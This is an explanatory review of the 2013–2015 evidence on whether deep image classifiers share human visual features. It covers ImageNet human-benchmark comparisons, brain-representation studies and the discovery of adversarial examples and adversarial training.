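# Whether deep networks learn the same visual features as humans: the 2014 evidence from adversarial examples and the debate since

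## What was expected in 2014, and what human-level accuracy meant

Deep neural networks are computer models that learn to sort images into categories from large collections of labeled examples. Between 2012 and 2015, their error rate on ImageNet, the best-known test of this ability, fell from 16.4% to just under 5%, roughly the level of a trained person. In the same years, researchers found that a change too small for anyone to notice could alter a network's answer. An input altered slightly and on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer is called an adversarial example. Researchers also found "fooling images", which people cannot recognize at all but which networks give familiar labels with near certainty.

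High accuracy suggests that networks relied on the same things in a picture as people do. Adversarial examples and fooling images suggest that they arrived at the same labels in some other way. Which interpretation is right depends a good deal on what "the same" means and on what the accuracy figures measured.

### How a convolutional network turns pixels into a label

The networks in question are convolutional networks. An image enters as a grid of numbers, for instance 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each. The first layer holds a set of filters, and each filter is a small patch of weights, say 7 by 7 pixels. The network slides the filter across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant:

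y = w · x + b

Here x is the patch of image, w the filter's weights and b the constant. The network then passes y through a function, usually max(0, y), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. This gives a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image.

The next layer applies its own filters to all the maps from the layer below together, so it responds to combinations of patterns, and later layers do the same. Pooling steps between layers keep only the strongest response in each small neighborhood, so exact position matters less. The last layers combine everything into one score per category. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes typical networks of the period, with 96 filters in the first layer, 19 to 22 layers of weights, and 1,000 scores at the end.

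A network learns its filters through training, starting from random weights. A training program feeds the network a batch of labeled images, compares its scores with the correct labels, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and shifts all the weights a little in that direction. Kaiming He and colleagues ran this procedure over their training images about 80 times, which took three to four weeks. The program corrects only toward the category label, so it does not favor a network that reaches the right label as a human would over one that reaches it in a way no person would.

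The labeled images came from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) give its history in a paper of the same name. The organizers collected photographs from Flickr and search engines and had people check them against 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are kinds of dog. The contest used about 1.2 million training images and 100,000 test images, and the organizers kept the test labels secret. Every image had one official label, even when it showed several things.

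A *feature* is a property of an image that a visual system computes and uses to decide what the image shows. Examples are an edge at some angle, a patch of fur and the outline of a wheel. If a network computes a property that doesn't influence its answer, that property is not a feature in this sense. A *representation* is the pattern of activity, in a network layer or a brain area, that stands for an image. In the next-to-last layer of the network that won the 2012 contest, this pattern is a list of 4,096 numbers, so each image is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

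An *invariance* is a change to the image that leaves a system's representation or answer the same. Engineers build in some invariances on purpose. For example, He and colleagues trained their network on random crops, mirror images, resized copies and copies with altered colors, all under the original label, so that it would learn to disregard those differences. Other invariances arise from training without anyone choosing them, and the only way to find out what they are is to change images and observe how the network responds.

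### Three things "the same features" can mean

The weakest claim is that networks and people give *the same answers* to the same ordinary photographs. Accuracy tests provide only limited evidence about this, because two systems can each score 95% and fail on different pictures.

A much stronger claim is that networks and people have *the same sensitivities and invariances*, meaning that any change to an image alters the network's answer exactly when it alters a person's. If f(x) is the network's answer to image x and h(x) is a person's, then for any image x and any change d, f(x + d) = f(x) exactly when h(x + d) = h(x). The claim is strong because "any change" includes changes that produce images no camera ever took and no test set contains. Adversarial examples are evidence about this claim.

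Lastly, the two might share *an arrangement of images*, with pictures that are close together in a network layer also close together in the brain area that handles object recognition. To test this, researchers compute how different each pair of images is within each system and correlate the two sets of differences. These can correlate even if no single filter matches any single neuron, and the result holds only for the pictures in the experiment.

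One of these claims can easily be true without another, and the ImageNet results already contained an example. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result for each category from any contest entry between 2012 and 2014, and grouped the categories by the real-world size of the object. After correcting for how much of the picture the object filled, they found 96.4% accuracy in naming very large things, such as mosques, boathouses and toyshops, which was about as good as for any other size class. Accuracy in locating these objects within the image was only 73.4%, against 82.4% for the next size down. They suggested that very large objects tend to appear in front of distinctive backgrounds, which help in naming the object but not in locating it. A network that labels a boathouse partly by the water around it can agree with a person who looks at the building, but the two could disagree if the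 same building stood in a car park.

Two systems could arrange a thousand unaltered photographs identically and still respond quite differently to one of them after small changes to its pixels.

### The accuracy record and the man-made 5.1%

The contest ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the classifier's five highest-scoring labels. The measure is lenient because an image may show several objects while the official label names only one.

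In 2012 a convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. The best official entry of 2013 reached 11.7%, and in 2014 a Google network called GoogLeNet reached 6.7%. By then every leading entry relied heavily on convolutional networks.

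Russakovsky and colleagues tried to measure how well a person would do, for comparison with the 6.7% figure. They built a web page that showed one test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with similar categories next to each other and 13 example photographs for each. The annotator could scroll or search the list and then clicked on up to five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which categories existed, so the published results come from two people who had practiced.

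One annotator trained on 500 images and then labeled 1,500 test images, taking about a minute each on average, though some dog breeds and bird species took several minutes. This annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images, and the difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.022). The other annotator trained on only 100 images, labeled 258, and had an error of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the correct category in the list.

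People later used "human-level performance on ImageNet" to mean the score of one well-practiced person on 1,500 images. A second annotator with less practice had more than twice the error rate. The two also failed on different images. On the 204 images that both labeled, counting an image as correct if either person got it right lowers the human error rate to 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

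The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. Russakovsky and colleagues went through the mistakes on the 1,500 images by hand. The rates imply about 102 errors for GoogLeNet and 76 for the annotator, and the main causes break down like this:

| Cause of the error | GoogLeNet | Annotator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several objects in the image | 24 | 12 |
| Object very small or thin | 22 | 0 |
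| Photo filter that distorts color or contrast | 13 | 0 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract depiction | 6 | 0 |
| Closely related categories, such as dog breeds | 7 | 28 |
| Annotator unaware that the category existed | – | 18 |
| Too few example photographs of the category | – | 4 |

Fifty of the annotator's 76 errors (the last three rows) came from not knowing enough about breeds, species or the contest's list of categories, not from failing to make out an ant on a stem or a scorpion in the form of a 3D-rendered robot. GoogLeNet handled the dog breeds well but had trouble with thin objects, photo filters, sketches and plush toys. Filters often changed GoogLeNet's answers but not the annotator's. Ordinary photographs therefore already gave evidence that the two had different invariances, although people mostly cite the paper for how close their error rates were.

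The annotator and GoogLeNet also failed on the same 30 of the 1,500 images. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect about five shared failures. Part of the excess must come from images that are hard for anyone to score on, either because they show many objects or because the official label is wrong, which Russakovsky and colleagues found in about five of the 1,500. The rest may reflect real similarity, but the counts don't show how much of the excess comes from similarity and how much from hard images.

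In February 2015 He and colleagues at Microsoft Research reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, which was 0.16 percentage points below the human figure. They described it as the first published result to surpass that figure on this challenge, and put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in the paper's subtitle. The result came from a combination of six networks; the best single network had an error of 5.71%. The human figure came from one person's performance on a sample of 1,500 images, and the sample size alone leaves an uncertainty of about one point in either direction. The result is therefore fairly read as a tie with that person.

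He and colleagues cautioned that the result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general", and that on everyday categories machines still made obvious errors in cases that are trivial for people. Their network classified every test image correctly in 113 of the 1,000 categories but missed 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights. They attributed its advantage over the annotator largely to fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, which are hard for most people even though they can easily recognize a dog.

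### The order of events

The first report of adversarial examples in deep image networks appeared in December 2013, about fourteen months before the claim that a network had passed the human benchmark on ImageNet. At the time of that report, the best official ImageNet entry had an error of 11.7%, more than double what the trained annotator would later score. The human benchmark came out in September 2014, with the person still ahead, and the claim to have passed it followed in February 2015.

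On narrower tasks, claims that networks matched or beat people came before adversarial examples. Kaiming He and colleagues note that convolutional networks had already done as well as people, or better, on traffic signs, handwritten digits and faces. For traffic signs and digits, they cite 2012 work by Dan Cireșan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber. These tasks had a few dozen categories at most and little clutter. Success on them is weaker evidence of shared features, because many different properties would separate the categories equally well in a small and uniform set of pictures.

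The early adversarial examples therefore cast doubt on an expectation about where a fast-improving technology was heading. The people who held that expectation had better reasons for it than an error rate.

### Grounds for expecting shared features

One reason was that convolutional networks descended from models of biological vision. In the middle of the twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that cells with complicated responses in the visual cortex get them by combining the outputs of simpler cells. Later models of biological vision repeated this step in a hierarchy of layers. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, point out that the successive layers of a convolutional network resemble that hierarchy. The newer networks differed from the older models in having more layers, typically seven to nine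 rather than three or four, and in being trained on millions of labeled images.

Another reason was that the learned filters looked familiar. He and colleagues describe the first-layer filters as mostly detectors of edges and textures, close to the patterns that neuroscientists use to model early visual cortex. For the higher layers, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University had published a method in 2013 that projects a unit's activity back into the image to show the pattern that activated it. Their pictures showed corners and color boundaries low in the network, textures further up, and recognizable things such as dog faces near the top. These pictures are suggestive, but they show only what activates a unit most among ordinary photographs, and the viewer supplies the description. A unit that responds to dog faces may also respond to something that appears in no photograph, and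 a method that starts from photographs will not reveal it.

The most systematic evidence came from neuroscience laboratories in 2014 and concerned inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the late stage of the primate visual pathway that supports object recognition. IT activity distinguishes objects despite differences in their position, size, pose and background, which an image classifier must also do.

Cadieu and colleagues, at MIT, made 1,960 test images by placing computer models of 49 objects, seven in each of seven categories, at random positions, sizes and angles on unrelated backgrounds. Two macaques looked at each image for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT cortex and 128 in V4, the area before it in the visual pathway. None of the networks had trained on these images.

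They mainly wanted to know how easily an object's category can be read off each representation. They fitted a series of classifiers to each representation, from nearly linear to very flexible, and measured the accuracy at each degree of flexibility. A representation is good if even a simple classifier does well on it. For fairness, they compared 80 recording sites with 80 network features and added noise to the network features to match the noise in the recordings.

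The network of Zeiler and Fergus matched the IT sites over the whole range of classifiers. When the comparison used 40 individual neurons instead of sites that each pool several, both that network and the 2012 contest winner outperformed the brain data. Models of the early visual areas performed near chance on the same images, so the task was not easy. Because the images varied so much, the result also means that the networks tolerated changes of position, size, pose and background about as well as IT cortex did. Cadieu and colleagues list what their images left out, including changes in lighting and texture, natural deformation, and objects that partly hide one another. The images also did not include changes designed to mislead a network.

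The word "rival" in the paper's title refers to this test of how well the categories can be separated. Two representations can separate seven categories equally well and have little else in common, so the team also tested how closely the networks resembled IT cortex in detail. Those results were more mixed. Network features predicted the responses of individual IT sites about as well as V4 recordings did, but no network accounted for all of the predictable variation. The sites that one network predicted well were almost exactly those that the other predicted well (a correlation of 0.96 across sites), while the match between the best network and V4 was much weaker (0.48). Cadieu and colleagues take this to suggest that V4 and the networks may capture different parts of what IT cortex does. The networks' arrangement of the 49 objects was closer to IT's than V4's was, but a gap remained that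 noise could not explain. For the two contest networks, the gap closed only after the team fitted a linear transformation from network features to the IT recordings.

Daniel Yamins, a member of the same group, led a companion study that year. He and his colleagues searched many network designs for one that recognized objects well, then tested whether it also predicted neural activity. According to Cadieu and colleagues, it predicted responses in both IT cortex and V4 and closely matched how those areas arrange images. Neuroscientists still treat the finding as a starting point, and *STSBench*, a 2026 paper about a different visual pathway, calls it a landmark. In the later comparison by Cadieu and colleagues, both contest networks predicted IT responses better than the model from Yamins's study, although nobody had selected them with neuroscience in mind.

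In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) compared 37 model representations with brain-scanner measurements of human IT cortex and with earlier recordings from monkeys. They used 96 color pictures of isolated objects, 92 of which the monkeys had also seen. For each brain and each model, they made a table of how different the activity patterns were for every pair of pictures, then correlated the tables.

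Most models captured a little of the brain's arrangement. The models that had learned without category labels all missed its two most striking properties, a sharp division between animate and inanimate things and a single cluster of human and animal faces. The 2012 contest network, trained on 1.2 million labeled images, did best. Its match with human IT cortex rose from layer to layer, and the last two layers came close to but did not reach the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the noise in the brain data.

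Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then built new features as weighted mixtures of the network's own, tuned on separate images to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from other objects, and bodies from other objects. With those mixtures the model reached the ceiling. This is weaker support for shared features than it may sound. It shows that the information needed for a human-like arrangement is present in the network and easy to extract. The network's own layers, as training had left them, were still less sharply divided by category than IT cortex was. (How such scores should be computed, and what a high one proves, later became a dispute of its own.)

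None of these researchers wrote that networks had learned the same features as people. Cadieu and colleagues say that whether the networks work by mechanisms similar to the primate visual system "is yet to be determined", and claim only that performance no longer rules it out, though they also call the networks "compelling models" of primate object recognition representations. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte put "may explain" in their title. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote of the potential to match human performance, but not of human features. It is hard to tell from such papers how many researchers privately believed something stronger, and it would be wrong to attribute a confident belief in shared features to the whole field. The 2014 papers do support the narrower view that networks trained to name objects had representations more like those of IT cortex than any earlier model's, and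 that further progress in accuracy might well bring the two closer.

### How the human benchmark changed

The 5.1% figure proved unreliable as a measure of what people can do. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with more people, more training and a better scoring method.

Comparing a classifier's single best label with the single official one is too strict. One photograph of a wedding party in front of a fence is officially labeled "picket fence", so a classifier that labels the wedding party instead is marked wrong. Top-5 error is too lenient. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a classifier that cannot tell them apart can list all five and be right on every turtle picture. Shankar and colleagues therefore had three experts review every distinct label that 72 networks had given to some 40,000 images and mark each one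 as correct or incorrect. About 18% of the images from the original validation set had more than one correct label. The new measure, multi-label accuracy, counts a system's single answer as right if it matches any of the correct labels.

Five of the paper's authors then trained for the test by practicing on groups such as terriers and monkeys, writing a guide to the confusing categories, and consulting a dog-show judge about the hard breeds. Each labeled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers had followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. On the ImageNet half, they scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best network of 2020 scored 95.5%. All five were 3 to 9 percentage points better than the networks of early 2015, when superhuman accuracy was first claimed. Three of the five had seen the test images months earlier,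 during the relabeling. The other two had not, and both still scored above the best network, one only barely.

Results differed by category in the same way as in 2014. On the 590 inanimate object categories, the best person got more than 99% right and the best network 95%. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

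On the newer test set, every person scored within one percentage point of their result on the original images. Every network lost accuracy, by roughly 5 to 8 points, including those trained on a thousand times more data. Nobody designed the new photographs to be difficult, and they look to people much like the originals, so some difference between the two sets affects the networks but not people.

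Two years later the overall ranking had turned around. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined by hand each of the 676 apparent mistakes that a large Google network had made on the relabeled images. They found 298 of them to be correct after all, or unclear, or the fault of a bad label. After these corrections they rescored that network (ViT-3B), another called Greedy Soups, and the best person from the 2020 study on the same 1,000 images:

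| Multi-label accuracy | All categories | Organisms | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Both networks beat the best person over all categories, although neither did on objects alone. The person led Greedy Soups on objects by only 0.2 points, or one image out of about 590. By 2022, the best networks labeled ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly about as often as the most thoroughly trained person anyone had tested, and people's lead on objects was nearly gone.

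Vasudevan and colleagues judged about 40% of ViT-3B's remaining errors to be major, meaning a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one, the network labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

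## Imperceptible changes that alter a network's answer, 2013–2014

The mistakes in the ImageNet comparisons all occurred on unaltered photographs. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues at Google, New York University and elsewhere reported a search for mistakes on slightly altered images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they started from images that a network labeled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make its answer wrong.

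Researchers had mostly assumed that a network with good test results would give the same label to an image and to a copy with changes too small to see, since such changes don't turn a chair into something else. An error on a chair photographed from a new angle would not have been surprising, because such a photograph differs in almost every pixel from those in the training set.

### Finding the smallest change

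Take an image x as a list of m numbers, one for each color value of each pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let f(x) be the network's label for the image, and let l be a wrong label that the researchers pick in advance. They want the smallest change r that makes the network label x + r as l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The exact problem is very hard for a deep network, partly because f jumps from one label to another and gives no hint on the way there. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with the network's loss, the measure of error that training pushes down, computed as if l were the correct answer:

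minimize c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The loss changes gradually as the pixels change, so the team could reduce it step by step with a standard optimization routine called L-BFGS. The constant c sets how heavily the size of the change is weighted against reaching label l, and the team searched for the value of c at which the solution just reaches l. Unlike training, the procedure keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. Because a network's loss has many local minima, the routine finds a change that works but may not be the smallest one.

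"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) tested such changes on AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The paper shows photographs picked at random, with no selection afterwards, and AlexNet labeled the altered version of every one "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. If distortion is defined here as in the rest of the paper, as the root mean squared change per pixel value, a typical value moved by less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The paper magnifies the differences tenfold to make them visible in print.

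The method also worked on a network with about a billion parameters, trained without labels on some 10 million YouTube images. A car detector built on top of that network failed to detect cars in slightly altered images. Szegedy and colleagues report that they succeeded for every network and every image they tried.

Random changes are much less effective than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.063 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large left the digits hardly readable, yet about half still received the right label. The direction of a change matters far more than its size. This also explains why nobody had found the problem by accident, since the crops and color shifts that engineers add during training cover only a few of the many possible directions.

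Every ostrich picture is a counterexample to the claim that networks and people have the same sensitivities and invariances, because the network's answer changes and a person's doesn't. The paper includes no experiment with people. The authors judged by eye that the changes were invisible, which is hard to dispute for changes this small on color photographs.

### Whether the same images mislead other networks

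One network's errors on adversarial images could result from its random starting weights or its particular training images. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues measured *transfer*, how often adversarial images made for one model also cause errors in another.

The first test in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" of whether images altered to fool one model also fool others used six models that classify handwritten digits: three linear classifiers, two networks with two hidden layers each, and one model built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input). Images made for the larger of the two-layer networks produced 20.3% errors in the smaller one, while random noise of greater magnitude produced none. Images made for the smaller network produced only 6.6% errors in the larger one. Some of the higher error rates are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. One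 heavily constrained linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of another network's adversarial images, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

In the second test, the team checked whether transfer still occurs between networks trained on different data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had different layer sizes (100 and 100 units in A, 123 and 456 in B). Network C had the same design as A but learned from the other half. All three misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits. The table gives their error rates on altered ones.

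| Altered digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made for A, smallest change (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B, smallest change (0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C, smallest change (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
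| Made for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transfer weakly, as expected, because the search stops as soon as an image crosses the boundary of the network it was working on. When the researchers enlarged these changes by about two-thirds (the paper gives 40%, which doesn't match its own figures), images made for A fooled B 98% of the time and C 43% of the time. Noise of the same size caused errors less than 3% of the time. In this small comparison, shared training data mattered more than shared design, since A and B fooled each other far more often than A and C did.

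These networks are simple and non-convolutional, and they were trained on tiny gray images. The distortion of 0.1 is also about fifteen times that of the ostrich pictures. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports only first impressions that convolutional networks such as AlexNet might behave similarly. Still, an accident of one network's training would not carry over to a network that had never seen the same images.

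### Single units, random directions and what transfer implies

The 2013 paper also examined the practice of interpreting a unit by the images that activate it most. If φ(x) is the layer's list of activations, these are the images with the largest values in one position of the list. Szegedy and colleagues searched for such images, then repeated the search with a random direction, which is a weighted mixture of all the units in the layer. This time they looked for images with a large value of φ(x) · v, where v is a list of random weights.

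The images picked out by random directions looked as meaningful as those picked out by single units. Among the digits, one unit picked out those with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction picked out those with a loop at the lower left. Random directions in AlexNet also picked out photographs with an obvious common theme. The comparison rests on the researchers' own impression of the pictures, without a count or outside judges. But it weakens the inference from "the images that activate this unit most are all dog faces" to "the network has a unit dedicated to dog faces", because random mixtures of units also pick out images with a common theme. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information about content lies in the layer's activity as a whole rather than in individual units.

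Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that the same altered image can fool two networks that have different internal representations. Suppose one network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the image and w is its final set of weights. A second network has representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The Qs cancel, so both networks give the same output for every possible image. Any change to the pixels therefore changes both outputs equally, although the networks' layers hold different patterns of activity.

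If Q is a random rotation and the layer has H units, a change made directly to the layer's activity affects the second network, on average, about √(2/(πH)) as much as the first, and is as likely to help as to harm. For 4,096 units, that is about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues tried both kinds of change on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the pixels usually carried over with little loss, but changes to inner layers mostly did not, apart from partial success at the first layer. Transfer of pixel changes is therefore good evidence that two networks compute similar functions from pixels to labels, but poor evidence that they represent images the same way internally.

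### How small changes add up

To explain adversarial images, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that they might be so rare that they never turn up in a test set, yet lie close to every image, as rational numbers lie among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the guess with a made-up classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative, getting irrational numbers right and rational numbers wrong. A real number picked at random is practically certain to be irrational, so this classifier would pass any test, yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. They also note that the guess doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

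The 2013 paper gives an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplied together they allow a change to grow almost 800,000 times. Szegedy and colleagues warn that these are worst cases. Small limits would rule out adversarial examples, but large ones don't prove that they exist.

A year later, two of the same authors, with Jonathon Shlens, proposed nearly the opposite of the rational-number picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that adversarial examples arise because networks respond too simply, almost linearly, to small changes.

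Consider a model that computes one score as a weighted sum, w · x. Change the image by η, and the score becomes

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose that no single input value may change by more than ε (epsilon), the *perturbation size*. This limit is called a *max norm* constraint. The change η that raises the score most moves every value by the full ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, so η = ε sign(w). With n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, the score rises by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

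A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and each value changes by ε = 0.007, each change shifts the score by 0.00007. When all the shifts go in the same direction, they add up to about 10.5. When the signs of the changes are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is 0.00007 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.03. The changes are the same size at every pixel in both cases, but the total effect is almost 400 times larger in the first. Szegedy and colleagues had measured this contrast between adversarial changes and noise.

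Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The model responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough to one over short distances. The common unit max(0, y) consists of two straight pieces, and designers choose such units because they make training easier. Let J(x) be the network's loss on image x with its correct label, and let g be the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, that is, the list of slopes that tell how fast the loss rises as each value rises. For a small change,

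J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g · η

The term g · η is a sum of products, one per pixel value. With each change limited to ε, each product is largest when the change is ε in the direction of the slope's sign. So the best change, as far as this approximation holds, is

η = ε sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses for every batch, whereas the 2013 search ran a long optimization for each image. For a linear classifier with two classes, it gives the exact worst case. Its success on deep networks offers some support for the linear account, because it ignores all curvature and ought to fail if curvature is what matters.

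In the paper's ImageNet example, an ε of 0.007 changed GoogLeNet's answer. This equals the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, after GoogLeNet converts its pixel values to real numbers. The error rates come from smaller tasks such as CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 color photographs in ten classes. A maxout network has units that each output the largest of several weighted sums.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
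| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An ε of 0.25 on MNIST is easy to see because it moves pixels a quarter of the way from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that each pixel in these images amounts to ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. The changes are visible, but they don't alter a person's answer, which is what the comparison with human vision requires.

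The linear account also explains transfer, in which adversarial images made for one network can cause errors in another. Goodfellow and colleagues altered an image of a digit step by step along the sign of the loss gradient and found that the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches, not tiny scattered pockets that two networks would be unlikely to share. The exact point matters little as long as the direction of the change roughly matches the gradient, so networks that learn similar weights from similar data will share many adversarial directions.

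Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier that data would produce. To test this, they used a deep maxout network to make adversarial digits, then ran them through a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular stored points. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network 54.3% of the time. Even the lower figure is high for a task with ten possible digits. The RBF network agreed about as often with the linear classifier, which they took to mean that it has a strong linear component. They claim only that linear behavior accounts for a significant share of the transfer of adversarial examples between models.

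The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. A model that responds only to inputs close to its stored examples becomes unsure about other inputs. But such models recognize little that differs from those examples, and the team's attempts to train deep versions ended in high error even on the training images.

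The same paper reported evidence against two other explanations. An average of twelve networks still had an error rate of 91.1% on images designed to fool the whole group, though averaging should have removed the problem if it came from the quirks of individual networks. A model that also learns to generate digits had an error rate of 97.5%, though it should have resisted if the problem were that classifiers never learn what real digits look like.

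### Training on the altered images

*Adversarial training* means training a model on worst-case altered images so that small changes to a natural image are less likely to change its answer. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a version on MNIST and brought a small network's ordinary test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a standard method, but their search for altered images was too slow to be practical. The gradient sign method takes little computation, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make new altered images at every training step. They trained on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its altered copy with the same label.

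With adversarial training, the maxout network's error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to about 0.78% in a larger version of the network. Pictures of the learned weights showed patterns that were more compact and easier to interpret. Networks trained instead with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits. This fits the arithmetic above, since random signs hardly change the score.

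The remaining mistakes were still confident, at 81.4% on average. And the 17.9% applies to the same one-step method that supplied the training images, so it puts no limit on what a longer search would find. (Later researchers trained against much stronger searches, with results that bear more directly on human-like features.)

### How Goodfellow and colleagues read the result

Goodfellow and colleagues make their strongest statement about what networks learn in the 2014 paper's review of earlier findings. They write that those findings suggest classifiers with excellent test results are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compare what the algorithms have built to a Potemkin village, after the sham settlements that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. In this comparison, the classifiers seem to have learned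 the concepts as long as they are tested on the kind of images that occur naturally.

Computer vision researchers commonly estimated how different two pictures look to a person by feeding both to a convolutional network and measuring the straight-line distance between the two lists of activations. Goodfellow and colleagues call the resemblance between this distance and perceived difference "clearly flawed" if two images that nobody can tell apart belong to completely different classes in the network's representation. However, a changed label alone doesn't establish a large distance between the activations, because an image near a boundary may cross it with a tiny step. The high confidence of the wrong answers makes this explanation less plausible, but the paper doesn't report the distances.

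Goodfellow and colleagues are less critical of deep networks than their Potemkin village comparison suggests. They stress that linear classifiers have the same weakness and, unlike deep networks, cannot overcome it. A network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still tells the classes apart, but standard training does not require it to learn one. On this reading, the weakness comes from the training objective and the preference for models that are easy to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues present it as something to fix.

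### What theory has since made of the linear account

The effect of the 10.5 shift in the worked example depends on the size of the original score. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of shift to score stays the same. Whether it does depends on how well the weights match the picture. Suppose the pixel values lie about 0.5 above or below mid-gray. If the weights form a template of the picture, so that their signs match it at every pixel, the score is about 750 and a shift of 10.5 hardly matters. If the signs are unrelated to the picture, the score is typically about 2, and the same shift is enough to reverse it.

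Tanay and Griffin tested whether enlarging images makes a linear classifier easier to fool. They enlarged images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, trained a linear classifier at each size, and measured how large a change would make 99% of its answers wrong. The change needed was about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. It was plainly visible and looked like an average 3 minus an average 7, unlike the meaningless speckle that fools GoogLeNet. They also built two classes of image for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so changing its answer requires turning the right half from black to white, which also changes a person's answer.

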